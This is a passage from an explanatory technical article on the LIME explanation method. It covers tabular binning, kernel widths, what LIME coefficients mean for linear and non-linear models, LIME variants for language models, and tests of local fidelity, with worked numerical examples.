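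The kernel in this example is simpler than the one LIME uses for text. With the default cosine kernel, deleting one of two words would halve the weight, and deleting the other would then cut it to less than a thousandth of that. The software also samples some versions more often than others. But the sign can also change in LIME's text software. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a small kernel width and positive at the default.

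### Tables of numbers

The original paper deals with text and images, but the software also handles tables, in which each instance is a row of values such as a patient's age and temperature. The black box needs a complete row, so the software can't switch a feature off by deleting its value and needs another way to do it. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure for continuous features.

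The software takes a set of rows, which need not be the black box's training data, and finds each feature's quartiles, the three values that divide the rows into four equal bins. If the quartiles for temperature are 36.5, 36.8 and 37.4 degrees, a patient with a temperature of 38.2 is in the top bin, and the reader will see the item "temperature above 37.4".

To make a perturbation, the software takes each feature in turn and picks one of its four bins at random, with equal chances. It then draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, whose mean and spread parameters come from the data in that bin. The black box receives these values. The surrogate receives a 1 for each feature whose new value is in the same bin as the instance's, and a 0 for each of the others.

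The weight of a perturbation depends on how many of its features fall in a different bin from the instance's. Each mismatch multiplies the weight by the same factor, so LIME's kernel for tables is the one in the "not bad" example. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) gives the default kernel width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With eight features, the factor is 0.89, much closer to the a = 1 case than to a = 0.1. Even a perturbation that differs from the instance in all eight bins has a weight of 0.41. Close matches are also rare. The chance that all eight bins agree is one in 65,536, so a run with 5,000 random perturbations will usually contain none that match in every bin.

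The bins are a crude measure of closeness. A temperature of 37.5 would count as the same as 41 but different from 37.3. The software also draws each feature independently, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg note, the perturbations don't reflect correlations in the data. For example, LIME may query the black box about a 20-year-old who has worked for 40 years, and the prediction will affect the coefficients.

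In the drug-dose model, the predicted chance of recovery peaks at 50 mg and falls off equally on both sides. Suppose dose is the only feature and the doses in the data are spread evenly from 0 to 100 mg, so each bin is 25 mg wide. For a patient on 30 mg, the prediction averages 86.2% inside the patient's bin and 69.5% outside it, so LIME would list "dose between 25 and 50 mg: +0.17". For a patient on 70 mg, it would list "dose between 50 and 75 mg: +0.17". Both statements are right, but the first patient's predicted chance of recovery would rise with a higher dose and the second's with a lower one.

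Garreau and von Luxburg see the bins as an aid to interpretation, because people would rather know that a feature's low value mattered than only that the feature did. Stadler and colleagues think binning loses information and doesn't generally make the result easier to interpret, even for a lay audience, so they fit the surrogate to the raw values, using perturbations centred on the instance. The two patients would then get slopes with opposite signs, which is more useful to a doctor considering a small change of dose. In the programming language R, the localModel package chooses separate bins for each instance, and the iml package uses none. Anyone who reports a "LIME explanation" for tabular data therefore needs to say which version produced it.

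### Drawbacks that the LIME paper concedes

Ribeiro and colleagues admit that some interpretable representations can't express what a model does. Their example is a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The presence or absence of patches can't explain this, because the brown tint belongs to the whole picture. If LIME replaces patches with their average colour, a sepia photograph stays sepia in every perturbation, and the model's output may hardly change. If it replaces them with grey, the tint fades as more patches go, but LIME spreads the credit over patches all across the picture without showing that colour is the reason. A yes/no input for "has a brown tint" would solve the problem, but someone would have to suspect that the tint matters before running LIME.

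"Why Should I Trust You?" concedes that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. It suggests estimating how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing this estimate to the user. The paper says the estimate could also guide the choice between linear surrogates and other kinds, but leaves this to future work.

Such an estimate would help, but it depends on the neighbourhood as much as the coefficients do. In the "not bad" example, one could measure fit by the share of the weighted variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces. At a = 1 this share is 45%, a clear sign of a poor fit. At a = 0.1 it is 89%, which suggests a good fit, even though the surrogate gives the version with neither word a score of 0.04 and the black box gives it 0.7. That version has a weight of only 0.01, so the error barely affects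 the measure.

### Submodular pick

SP-LIME picks a few explained instances to represent the whole model, up to a budget B, the number of explanations the user is willing to read. It uses LIME to explain every instance in a collection and puts the absolute values of the coefficients in a table, with a row for each instance and a column for each input. For text, an input's importance is the square root of its column's total, so words that matter in many explanations score highly. The coverage of a set of instances is the total importance of the inputs that appear in at least one of their explanations, so an explanation that only repeats words already covered adds nothing. Finding the best set of B instances is computationally intractable in general, so SP-LIME starts with none and repeatedly adds the instance that increases coverage most. Coverage is *submodular*, meaning that an instance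 never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it, and this guarantees that the step-by-step method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Because the table holds absolute values, SP-LIME ignores whether a coefficient is positive or negative. Once it has picked a review in which "not" counts as positive, a review in which "not" counts as negative adds no coverage for that word, although the user would learn more about the model from seeing both. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't work out how to measure importance for images, where a patch in one picture has no counterpart in the next.

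### What people use LIME for now

LIME is still widely used ten years after its release. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original paper by January 2025. They survey dozens of variants, including some for graphs, for time series such as heart signals, and for audio, where the interpretable inputs can be a recording's vocals and drums. They found code for only half of the techniques, so many developers compare a new variant only with standard LIME.

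LIME is commonly applied to medical images. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses it to explain three lung cancer classifiers, with 1,000 perturbations per image. It divides each image into the same patches for all three classifiers, so differences between the explanations can't come from the segmentation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes LIME's use on tissue slides as limited, because the results are very sensitive to segmentation and kernel width, and because blanking out patches produces tissue that doesn't look real. It recommends that researchers always report the segmentation, kernel width and sampling parameters.

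*Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) uses LIME on fake news detectors. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) uses it to explain neural networks that detect faults in power systems and predict the energy use of buildings. The framework passes the results to a large language model, which writes them up in five points for readers without technical training. This makes the numbers easier to read, but the language model works from a summary of the explanation, not from the black box, so it can't recover an interaction that the surrogate missed.

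For text classifiers, several researchers now want to replace the deletion step. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that deleting words turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", which is unlike anything the black box learned from, so its response may be unreliable. They have a language model fill the gaps with other words, so that every perturbation is a fluent sentence. Half of the perturbations are meant to preserve the predicted category and half to change it. With only 20 perturbations per instance, their word rankings agreed with what people had marked as important 34% to 135% better than LIME's did on three datasets. But this measures how plausible the explanations are to people, not how faithful they are to the black box. The coefficients also change meaning, because a zero now means that another word has replaced the original rather than that the word is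 missing, so their values depend on which words the language model chose.

Text generated by a language model poses a further problem, because LIME needs the response to be a number. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability that the model would generate the same statement again. They delete random sets of sentences from the documents the model was given, record how this probability changes on a logarithmic scale, and fit a sparse linear surrogate with Lasso. Its coefficients show which sentences led to the statement. This follows LIME's approach but omits the proximity weights. In one example, a model used a text of 98 sentences to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica, and 32 perturbations were enough to trace the answer mainly to two sentences. A linear surrogate worked well there, unlike in the "not bad" example, because removing both sentences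 had nearly the same effect as the two separate removals added together.

Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead score how similar each new output is to the original one and use that score in place of a probability. They limit the number of perturbations to a small multiple of the number of text units to save queries, and alter only a few units at a time, which keeps the perturbations close to the instance. The explanation then depends on the similarity measure as well as the model, and different measures can rank the same sentences differently.

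*RoPE-LIME* (2026) reduces the cost further by querying the closed model only once, for the text to be explained. It then runs the perturbed prompts through a smaller open model and fits LIME's weighted regression to the changes in that model's probabilities. The coefficients therefore describe how the smaller model responds, and they apply to the closed model only if the two respond to the prompt in similar ways. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) move further from LIME. They consider single words too ambiguous to serve as units and perturbing each prompt separately too expensive, so they train one network on many of a model's prompts and responses to assess which sentences belong together. They use it to train a second network to mark the influential sentences in a new prompt, with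 no further queries to the language model. They acknowledge that this shows association, not causation. LIME at least changes the input and observes how the black box responds.

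## What a LIME coefficient says about an input

We can learn what a LIME coefficient means by running LIME on a model we already understand. If the model is a linear formula, we can see how each input changes the response and check whether the coefficients agree. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first mathematical analysis of this kind, for a simplified version of LIME for tabular data. Their *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extended it to the default software, leaving out only the small ridge penalty and the step that selects K inputs.

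### The value a coefficient settles on

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same instance give slightly different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with enough perturbations each coefficient comes close to a fixed value, and they give a formula for that value. For a model with ten features that outputs probabilities, the proof requires more than ten quadrillion perturbations, but this is a worst case. In their experiments with ten and twenty features, the default 5,000 perturbations gave coefficients close to the formula's values.

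The formula is simplest when the kernel is so wide that every perturbation counts equally:

coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (average response in the instance's bin − average response overall).

Here p is the number of bins for each feature, four by default, and both averages are over the perturbations. The overall average includes the instance's own bin, and the factor p/(p − 1) corrects for this exactly. The coefficient is therefore the average response when the feature is in the instance's bin, minus the average when it is in any other bin. For the patient on 30 mg, this was 86.2% minus 69.5%, or about +0.17. With a narrower kernel, the formula uses weighted averages, as in the "not bad" example.

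The formula compares one range of a feature's values with all the others, so it doesn't show how the prediction changes when the feature rises or falls a little.

### Linear models and unused inputs

If the black box is linear, a feature's LIME coefficient is its slope times the difference between the feature's average value in the instance's bin and its average in the other bins. The kernel width makes no difference. In an additive model, a feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's own curve. The explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so the coefficients for a random forest are the averages of the coefficients for its trees.

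An input that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, however complicated the rest of the model is. LIME draws each feature independently, so moving an ignored feature from one bin to another doesn't change the model's average response. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this with a non-linear model of wine quality that ignored six of its inputs, and all six coefficients were zero apart from sampling noise. So if a patient's ID number still has a clearly non-zero coefficient after many perturbations, the model uses the ID number.

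LIME may give a nonzero coefficient to an input that the model does not use for the instance being explained. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model whose response depends only on x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative, and only on x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. Suppose the two formulas are x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄, and the model has six inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10. For an instance with x₆ = −1 and a value of 1 for each of the first four inputs, the response comes from x₁ and x₂ alone. With default settings, LIME gives x₁ and x₂ coefficients of 1.73 each, but it also gives x₃ and x₄ 1.60 each, because x₆ is positive in almost half of the weighted perturbations. The coefficient of x₆ is zero because the average response is the same whether x₆ is negative or positive.

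Amoukou and Brunel count it as a failure when a method gives importance to inputs like x₃ and x₄. A small change would make x₃ matter here, because x₆ = −1 is close to the switch. But this doesn't justify giving x₃ importance, since the coefficients would be the same at x₆ = −9, where no small change would make x₃ matter.

The guarantee for linear models does not extend even to basic classifiers such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and then converts the total nonlinearly into a probability. The effect of one input on the probability therefore depends on the others. The blog post *evaluating local explanations with mias* reports that LIME explains linear regression faithfully, but not logistic regression or another simple classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* used models whose additive structure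 reveals the correct explanation. On thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones, LIME and the four other methods tested all eventually gave importance to the wrong features.

### Equal slopes with opposite signs

For a linear model, a LIME coefficient is difficult to interpret because the gap that multiplies the slope can be positive, negative or zero, depending on the instance.

Suppose a feature has a positive slope s and its values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, with an average of 0. The averages of the four default bins are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An instance at 1 is in the third bin, so its coefficient is 4/3 × 2.5s, or 3.33s. An instance at −1 is in the second bin, so its coefficient is −3.33s, even though adding 1 to the feature raises the response by s in both cases.

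With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The instances at 1 and −1 are now both in the middle bin and get a coefficient of zero, however large s is. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this comparison on a linear model with ten features. Changing from four bins to five moved all ten coefficients to nearly zero for the same model and instance.

| Value of the feature | True slope | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins | Kernel SHAP |
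|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | s | −10s | −10s | −7s |
| −3 | s | −3.33s | −5s | −3s |
| −1 | s | −3.33s | 0 | −s |
| 1 | s | 3.33s | 0 | s |
| 3 | s | 3.33s | 5s | 3s |
| 7 | s | 10s | 10s | 7s |

The signs make sense if each coefficient is read as comparing the response in one range with the response in the others. For the instance at −1, LIME gives "between −5 and 0" a negative coefficient, and values in that range do produce a lower response, on average, than values in the other ranges. Readers who ignore the range may wrongly conclude that the feature lowers the response.

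For example, suppose a model's probability of flu rises steadily with temperature, and LIME lists "temperature below 36.5" in red, as evidence against flu. A doctor will understand that the lack of a fever counts against flu. If the item were instead a low level of a blood marker she had never heard of, she could easily think that a higher level would make flu even less likely, when in the model it would make flu more likely.

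Kernel SHAP, a popular alternative to LIME, also gives a coefficient that changes sign between −1 and 1, as the last column of the table shows. It measures contributions relative to an average, so a zero is reasonable for a feature with an average value. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg give its coefficient as the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. Kernel SHAP's coefficient therefore changes gradually, while LIME's jumps from −3.33s to 3.33s as the feature passes 0. With five bins, LIME's coefficient is zero from −2 to 2.

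Choosing an even number of bins doesn't rule out zeros either. Incomes, for instance, are skewed by a few very high values. Suppose a linear model scores loan applicants, and the average incomes in the four default bins are $20,000, $35,000, $55,000 and $110,000. The average of the first, second and fourth is $55,000, the same as the third. Every applicant in the third bin gets a coefficient of zero for income, even if the model relies on income more than on anything else. So although a non-zero coefficient shows that the model uses an input, the model may also use inputs whose coefficients are zero.

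The coefficients can also misrank the inputs. Suppose two features have the same spread as before, but one has slope 1 and a value of 7, and the other has slope 2 and a value of 1. With four bins, their coefficients are 10 and 6.67, so the first feature ranks higher, even though the same change in the second would change the response twice as much. In their first analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg tested the formula 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both inputs matter equally. The coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 brought the second to zero. That version of LIME weighted perturbations by their actual distance from the instance. In the default software, the kernel width can't make a linear model's coefficient vanish in this way, but the choice of bins can. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against giving much weight to the size of the coefficients.

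### One explanation for a whole box

The bins divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and Garreau and von Luxburg show that all instances in the same box get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. This is because LIME uses the instance only to look up its bins, then draws and weights perturbations the same way for every instance in the box.

In the drug-dose model, patients on 26 mg and 49 mg are both in the 25 to 50 mg bin, so LIME gives both "dose between 25 and 50 mg: +0.17". The model predicts a 78.5% chance of recovery for the first patient and 90.0% for the second. One more milligram would add almost a percentage point for the first and practically nothing for the second. The surrogate outputs the same number for both patients, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

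Garreau and von Luxburg see some benefit in giving all instances in a box the same explanation, because a small change to an instance usually leaves it in the same box and so doesn't affect the explanation. When the change crosses a boundary, the explanation can be completely different. Shared explanations also matter less for tables with many features. With ten features there are about a million boxes, and few real instances will share one.

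### A distant bump

Because LIME averages over whole bins, a coefficient can come from the model's behavior far from the instance. Suppose a model has two inputs, again spread evenly from −10 to 10. It outputs 1 when both are between 5 and 10, and 0 everywhere else. The instance (7, −7) is in a large region where small changes to either input don't affect the output.

With a very wide kernel, x₁ still gets a coefficient of +0.25. When x₁ is between 5 and 10, a quarter of the perturbations also have x₂ in that range, so the average response is 0.25. Otherwise the response is always 0. x₁ gets the same coefficient for the instance (7, 7), which is inside the bump. The default kernel separates the two instances somewhat, giving 0.34 inside the bump and 0.22 for the distant instance. A reader who saw the 0.22 would expect the output to fall if x₁ were lower, but the output is already 0.

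Garreau and von Luxburg found this effect in a decision tree trained on a bump, and also in smooth models built from bell-shaped curves. The instance has to line up with the bump in at least one feature, as (7, −7) does in x₁. They expect the effect to be less visible in tables with many features, where such alignments are rarer. This is right for a bump that depends on all the features, but if the bump depends on only two, adding eight features that the model ignores doesn't change the 0.25. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that weighting each perturbation by its actual distance from the instance, instead of by the number of matching bins, might reduce the problem.

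### Images

Images have no bins, but *What does LIME really see in images?* derives a very similar formula. When the kernel is wide, a patch's coefficient is the model's average response with the patch visible minus its average response with the patch hidden. The coefficient's meaning therefore depends on what LIME puts in place of a hidden patch.

For a model that is linear in the pixels, a patch's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. If the patch already matches its replacement, the coefficient is zero. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a handwritten digit on a black background, using black as the replacement colour. The model had large weights in one corner of the image, but the patch there was entirely black, so its coefficient was zero.

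The default replacement, a patch's own average colour, can hide even more. Filling a patch with its average shade doesn't change a grey picture's total brightness, so a model that measures only that brightness gives every perturbation the same response, and every patch gets a coefficient of zero.

Garreau and Mardaoui also analyse a model that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are lit and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape is inside one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0, which is ideal. If the shape extends over m patches and LIME replaces hidden patches with black, each of those m patches gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(m − 1), or 1/2 for two patches, even if it contains only a tiny part of the shape.

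With five patches, each coefficient is about 0.06. Hiding one patch lowers the output from 1 to 0, because the model needs every part of the shape, but someone who subtracts the coefficient from the output, as with the newsgroup post, would expect 0.94. The coefficient is small because the other four patches are rarely all visible in the same perturbation, and when any of them is missing, hiding the fifth makes no difference. The number of patches the shape covers depends on the segmentation algorithm, which has nothing to do with the model.

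For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui find that LIME's coefficients resemble those of integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's slope along a straight path from the replacement image to the original, then multiplies this by how much each pixel changes between the two. They added up the results within each patch and compared the five highest-scoring patches with LIME's top five. For a very simple network, 99% of the patches on either list were on both. For Google's Inception network the figure was 35%, well above the 5% expected by chance. So even for a smooth network, the slope relevant to LIME's coefficients is an average along this path, which can differ greatly from the slope at the original image.

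### Text

Mardaoui and Garreau reach similar conclusions about text. If a model only checks whether a certain word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. They also consider a model that outputs 1 if a review contains either "food" or both "about" and "everything". When a review contains all three words, LIME gives them clearly positive coefficients and the rest nearly zero. In both cases, the coefficients correctly identify the words the model checks for.

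The sizes of the coefficients are harder to use. For a long review and a wide kernel, their results imply coefficients of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words. But deleting "food" from the review changes nothing, because "about" and "everything" remain, and deleting either of those changes nothing, because "food" remains. The shape detector had the opposite problem, with small coefficients for patches that were each indispensable. In both cases, the coefficient correctly gives the average effect over perturbations with many parts missing, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing one part from the original.

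Mardaoui and Garreau also study linear models that use TF-IDF scores. A word's score is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in other documents, and the scores are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. LIME's coefficient for a word is then about 1.36 times the word's weight in the model times its score. The coefficient has the right sign and is proportional to the word's contribution, which they consider desirable. The extra 36% arises because LIME deletes words at random, which increases the scaled scores of the remaining words. If no single word dominates the document, deleting one word alone lowers the response by roughly its weight times its score, so the coefficient overstates the effect of that deletion by about a third.

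### Turning the bins off

For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins, or none, if the exact value of a feature matters. More bins make the coefficients finer but don't change what the sign means. As the number of bins grows, the coefficients in the linear example approach kernel SHAP's, so an instance at 1 gets a coefficient of s and an instance at −1 gets −s.

Without bins, the surrogate receives the feature's actual value, and its coefficient is a slope. If the black box is linear with slope s in that feature, instances at 1 and −1 both get the coefficient s. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analyse a version without bins called C-LIME. It draws perturbations from a bell curve centred on the instance, weights them equally, and fits a linear regression to the features.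 Agarwal and colleagues prove that with many perturbations the coefficients equal the black box's average gradient over that bell curve. SmoothGrad, another explanation method, computes the same average but, unlike C-LIME, needs access to the model's gradients.

In the drug-dose model, the patients on 26 mg and 49 mg, who got identical explanations before, would get slopes of +0.96 and +0.04 percentage points per milligram. The distant bump would also disappear from the explanation as long as the bell curve is too narrow to reach it. However, a narrower curve loosens the limit that Agarwal and colleagues prove on how fast explanations can change between nearby instances.

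Slopes also have drawbacks. They depend on units, so a slope per dollar of income and a slope per year of age can't be ranked until the features are on a common scale. They are also zero for an input at its optimum, like the 50 mg dose. C-LIME doesn't limit the number of inputs in an explanation, so someone would have to add a limit to keep explanations short for tables with many columns.

Anyone who turns the bins off in the standard software also needs to set it to draw perturbations around the instance. Otherwise, according to LIME's documentation, it draws them around the average of the data. The kernel gives more weight to perturbations near the instance, but with many features it is too wide to correct for the off-centre sampling. Suppose a table has eight features, the black box is the drug-dose model, and the average dose in the data is 60 mg. For a patient on 40 mg, the default kernel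 width gives a slope of about −0.25 percentage points per milligram, because the weighted perturbations are centred on about 56 mg, past the peak. The true slope at 40 mg is +0.4, which C-LIME would find.

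## Whether the explanation matches the model near the instance

Ribeiro and colleagues require explanations to be locally faithful. Anyone who can query both the surrogate and the black box can check this, but the result depends on which inputs the person checking counts as near the instance.

### Measuring fidelity

The usual check is to give both models the same inputs, square the difference between their outputs, and take the average. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes this as

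D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²],

where f is the black box, g is the surrogate, and E is the average over inputs X from a stated distribution. That distribution can differ from the one LIME used to fit the surrogate. Real outcomes don't enter the formula, so a surrogate that copies the black box's mistakes gets a good score, as it should.

The drug-dose model shows how much the choice of inputs matters. For a patient on 30 mg, one possible surrogate is the straight line that touches the curve at that dose, giving the correct 82% and adding 0.8 percentage points per milligram. Another is a flat line at the curve's average, about 73%.

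| Doses in the comparison | Error of the sloping line | Error of the flat line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mg | 0.00008 | 0.0086 |
| 0 to 100 mg | 0.136 | 0.022 |

For doses near the patient's own, the sloping line has about a hundredth of the flat line's error. Over the whole range, it has six times the flat line's error, because it keeps climbing after the curve has turned down. So a claim that a surrogate has high fidelity is incomplete without the range of inputs. Shrinking the range to the instance alone doesn't help, because a flat line at 82% also matches the black box perfectly at 30 mg, and the doctor would conclude from it that the dose doesn't matter.

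The surrogate's error also has to be compared with something, because even a constant will have a small error where the black box's output hardly varies. Burger therefore divides the surrogate's error by that of a simple reference, such as a constant, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the reference, and a negative score means that it does worse. LIME's software returns a score of this kind, R², with each explanation, using the average response as the reference. However, it calculates R² on the same perturbations it used to fit the surrogate. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, point out that LIME implementations, as far as they know, don't hold back any perturbations for testing, so a surrogate could overfit a small sample. This is a minor worry with 5,000 perturbations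 and a handful of coefficients. A bigger problem is that R² measures the fit over the neighbourhood LIME sampled, which may be much larger than the one the reader has in mind.

### The recall test of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words each prediction used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews as positive or negative, limiting each model to at most ten features (here, words) per review. One dataset contained book reviews and the other DVD reviews, each with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. For each test review, they counted how many of the words the model used also appeared in LIME's explanation. With K = 10 and 15,000 perturbations per review, LIME found more than 90% of the words the model used on average, for both kinds of model and both datasets.

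The LIME paper also tested a greedy procedure that removes words one at a time. It did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, which is an advantage here.

But the test measures only whether an explanation includes the words the model used, so reversing every sign or putting the words in the wrong order wouldn't change the score. If a model used four words, LIME could list those four along with six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The logistic regressions were also fairly easy cases for a linear surrogate.

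A second test comes closer to checking direction, because a surrogate with the wrong signs would do badly on it. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and checked whether each prediction changed when they removed those features from the review. A simulated user tried to predict this from the explanation alone, by taking the untrustworthy words out of the surrogate's sum. LIME did best of four methods on all four types of black box. But a surrogate only has to put one altered version of each review on the correct side of a threshold, which is far less than matching the black box throughout a neighbourhood.

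### How local the default neighbourhood is

For tables of numbers, LIME's default neighbourhood is so wide that "local" barely describes it. A perturbation that matches the instance in none of its bins still gets a weight of 0.41, whether the table has eight features or fifty. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives this weight as exp(−d/2ν²), where d is the number of features and ν is the kernel width. The default width grows with the square root of d, so d cancels out.

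Sources differ on the default width, however. The weight of 0.41 assumes the default width in LIME's documentation, 0.75 times the square root of d. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as the square root of 0.75d, which makes the weight 0.51. The kernel in the 2016 paper has no 2 in the denominator, so with the documented width it would give 0.17. Readers who need the exact figure can check the code of the version they are running.

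In a table with eight features and four bins each, a random perturbation differs from the instance in six features on average. Weighting the perturbations with LIME's documented default kernel lowers that average only to 5.8. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, conclude that the default can't be considered truly local.

A user can set a smaller width, but then too few perturbations are close enough to the instance to count. Of 5,000 perturbations of this table, only about two will differ from the instance in at most one feature. If the kernel were narrow enough to ignore the rest, the explanation would depend on those two. Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME's coefficients vanish when the kernel is very narrow, and that many more perturbations are needed before they stabilise. They recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. A large width reduces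 both problems, but it gives up the small neighbourhood that local fidelity was supposed to describe.

The choice of width can reverse an explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, on data about wines and explained one prediction at many widths. The coefficient of the third feature was positive at some widths and negative at others. They call this worrying because a user who trusts LIME would draw opposite conclusions about the same wine and model, depending on the width. The coefficient of "bad" in "not bad" changed sign for the same reason.

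If a coefficient changes sign when the kernel width changes, the black box must be combining that feature with others, and no single signed number will describe the feature's effect. This is because, with the default bins and weights, the width has no effect on the coefficients of an additive model, apart from sampling noise and the small ridge penalty. Running LIME at several widths is therefore an easy way to find coefficients that a reader shouldn't take at face value.

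### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that no surrogate can be faithful everywhere unless the black box is simple. They show that LIME and seven other methods all approximate the black box around an instance, but differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Their theorem uses a distance, d(f, G), between the black box f and a family of surrogates G, such as linear models. Each surrogate in G has a worst-case error over the whole input space, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these errors.

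If a surrogate's error stays below some small limit throughout one neighbourhood of the instance, then by the theorem there is always a second neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). This second neighbourhood can be the straight line from the instance to the input where the surrogate's error is largest. The error there is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the smallest worst error that any surrogate achieves.

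For the dose curve, the best straight line from 0 to 100 mg is flat at 65% and is never off by more than 25 percentage points. So, by the theorem, any linear explanation of this model is off by at least 25 points at some dose in that range. The tangent to the curve at 30 mg is off by 98 points at 100 mg, where it predicts a 138% chance of recovery.

The theorem is less damaging to LIME than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may stretch to the far end of the input space, where LIME was never meant to be accurate. Between 20 and 40 mg, the same line is never off by more than two points. The theorem also concerns the largest error in a neighbourhood, so the average error could be small even in the second one. And it doesn't imply any error if the black box belongs to the family of surrogates, because d(f, G) is then zero. The theorem does imply, as Han and colleagues stress, that the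 best explanation is defined only for a given neighbourhood, as the surrogate with the smallest error there.

Their experiments are more useful to someone choosing a method. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases with several methods. They then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME was among the best methods when they set these features to zero, but methods based on the model's slope did better when they added a little random noise instead. LIME is fitted to perturbed inputs in which some features are missing altogether, so it does well when the test also removes features. A doctor could therefore use LIME to find out what the model would predict if a symptom were absent, but would need a slope-based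 method to find out the effect of a slightly higher temperature.

### Larger errors close to the instance

In a small experiment, Burger found that surrogates were less accurate close to the instance than further out, unlike the sloping line for the dose. The data were 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, a standard toy problem, and the black box was a neural network trained to tell the crescents apart. Burger chose 50 instances to which the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 of belonging to one crescent. Around each one, Burger drew perturbations from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, used 3,000 of them to fit a surrogate, and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

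| Distance from the instance | Share of test perturbations | Average squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The squared disagreement between the two models' probabilities was twice as large close to the instance as it was overall. The typical gap there was 33 percentage points. Relative to a constant, the surrogates scored 0.74 overall but only 0.26 in the inner region. The overall score barely reflects this weaker fit because so few perturbations land in the inner region, and even fewer do as features are added. With ten features and the same radius, only about one in 675 million of Burger's perturbations would have landed there.

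These surrogates were logistic regressions fitted without proximity weights, so the figures don't directly measure the size of LIME's errors. Burger also picked the hardest instances, since the network's output changes fastest where it is undecided. A surrogate would probably have done better near an instance in the middle of a crescent, where the output is close to 0 or 1 in every direction. But undecided cases are often the ones people want explained. LIME's default weights for tabular data hardly favour close perturbations, so LIME could have the same problem without its R² revealing it. A user can check by drawing fresh perturbations very close to the instance and comparing the surrogate's outputs with the original model's.

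### Perturbations that could not exist

Because LIME's sampling ignores correlations between features, LIME also learns from combinations of values that would never occur in practice. Burger measured this effect on tumour data, using average radius and average perimeter, which are almost perfectly correlated. Burger drew perturbations from bell curves around real cases and counted those that lay unusually far from any real tumour, by a standard that about 10% of real cases would also fail. When the two features varied independently, 66% of the perturbations failed, compared with 12% when they varied together as they do in the data. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both figures were about 7%.

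Some perturbations are physically impossible. Burger took five numerical features from US census records: age, years of education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. When Burger added normally distributed noise to each feature, 72.9% of the perturbations broke a physical constraint. When the noise preserved the correlations between features, the figure was 73.2%. Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses. If a person's gains and losses are both zero, independent noise makes each of them negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of perturbations.

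LIME's own sampler produced impossible inputs only 0.2% of the time. The rate for plain noise was 350 times higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because they come from tests on different features. The LIME test used age, working hours and four categories such as occupation, and left out capital gains and losses, which could have taken impossible values. Burger had also turned off LIME's default bins, which keep sampled values from falling below the lowest value in the data. In a further experiment with the same six features, a detector flagged 36% of LIME's perturbations as unlike the real records, against 10% of real records held back for comparison.

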